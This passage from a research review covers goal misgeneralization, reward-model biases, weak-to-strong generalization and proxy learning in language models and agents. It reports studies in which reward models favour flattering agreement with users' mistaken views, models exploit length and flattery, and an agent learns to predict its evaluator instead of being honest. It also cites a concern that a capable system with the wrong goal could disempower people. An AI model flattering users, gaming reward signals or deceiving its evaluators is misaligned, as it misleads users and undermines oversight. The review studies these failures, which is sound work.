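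Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position by removing one or a few directions from the model's internal representation. The same approach did not work for agreement with users, because it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes evidence that optimizing a language model to exploit either length or flattery also increases the other. It also notes that longer answers are sometimes more informative, so length is not a purely spurious feature.

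*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average reward-model scores of 64 answers that agree with a user's mistaken view and 64 that correct it. Agreement scored higher on some prompts across several benchmarks and types of reward model. A language model that learns to flatter from such scores is doing what training rewarded, so its flattery is a case of goal misspecification rather than misgeneralization.

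*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn to predict its evaluator's judgement instead of being honest, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Both goals lead to the same answers during such training, so they can be hard to tell apart until the evaluator is wrong.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, they will have to learn from imperfect labels. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, a setup called *weak-to-strong generalization*. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyzed the case where the minority group makes up a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of the teacher's labelled data and $\eta_u$ of the student's unlabelled data.

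Their theory uses regression with many features. If the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, their errors at a test minority share $\eta_t$ are proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } p_T+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2R,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2R.$$

Here $p_T$ is at least 2 and measures the complexity of the teacher's representation, and $R$ measures how far apart the groups are. The student in effect learns the teacher's average answer on the student's mix of data, and the teacher is most accurate on a mix like the one it trained on. With equal shares, the student always does better than the teacher. With $\eta_\ell=0.4$, $\eta_u=0.1$ and a balanced test set, the student does worse once $R$ exceeds $12.5\,(p_T-1)$.

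Balancing only the student's data can therefore reduce the student's advantage over the teacher. Liu and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds and three similar image datasets, using pretrained vision models and training only the last layer. They did not test language models. When the teacher's data had the usual imbalance, the student's gain over the teacher was largest when its own data was similarly imbalanced, and shrank as that data became more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes it less for confidently disagreeing with the teacher, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

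### Where the argument is weakest

The memorization step requires a model that can fit nearly all its training data. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and their loss stays well above zero, so they mostly do not fit this text completely. Post-training can involve several passes through a small dataset, which a large model might fit completely. *Chunky Post-Training* does not report whether Tülu 3 fit its post-training data this closely.

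A model that can memorize the exceptions may still not rely on the proxy. Larger pretrained classifiers often did better on minority groups, probably because their core features were better. More varied training data also helps by including a larger share of cases where the proxy fails. Collecting more data with the same mix does not have this effect. Ten times as many examples would contain about ten times as many exceptions to both the proxy and the intended rule, so the memorization argument for the proxy would be as strong as before.

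A classifier's features are also not goals, since a network can detect water without planning to find it. Langosco and colleagues say that failures of goals and failures of ability are hard to separate in supervised learning. For agents, they propose checking whether behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits a fixed policy without a goal. The check distinguished the two kinds of failure in a small grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

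Language-model agents are harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but was also influenced by useless goal-like objects. A learned association between keys and progress in games could explain this even if the agent had no separate goal of collecting keys.

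### What researchers claim, and what would test the rest

Langosco and colleagues argue that training on an objective does not guarantee that a system will pursue it, and that a highly capable system with the wrong goal could disempower people. Their experiments demonstrate the first point in small games, while the second is a concern about future systems. They also say their work does not demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model runs its own internal search for ways to achieve an objective.

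Other researchers make more limited claims. Brown and Young hope to extend their method to frontier systems but tested it only in mazes. Liu and colleagues cite supervising superhuman models as motivation. *Chunky Post-Training* attributes the failures it describes to identifiable data that developers can fix. None of these works shows that larger models are more likely to learn proxy goals because they can memorize exceptions.

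A direct test would be to fine-tune models of several sizes on the same data, with a known proxy and a chosen share of exceptions to it, and compare how they behave on the training exceptions and on new ones. If larger models memorize the exceptions, they should do well on those from training and badly on new ones. A model that ignores exceptions would fail on both, while one that has learned the intended rule would succeed on both. Varying the number of passes through the data would show whether the gap appears only once a model fits all the training data.

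For agents, researchers could compare a fixed set of levels with freshly generated ones across several network sizes. They would also need to offer the agents new choices, as Brown and Young did, to tell whether any failure reflects a consistent preference for the proxy or a habit tied to particular levels.
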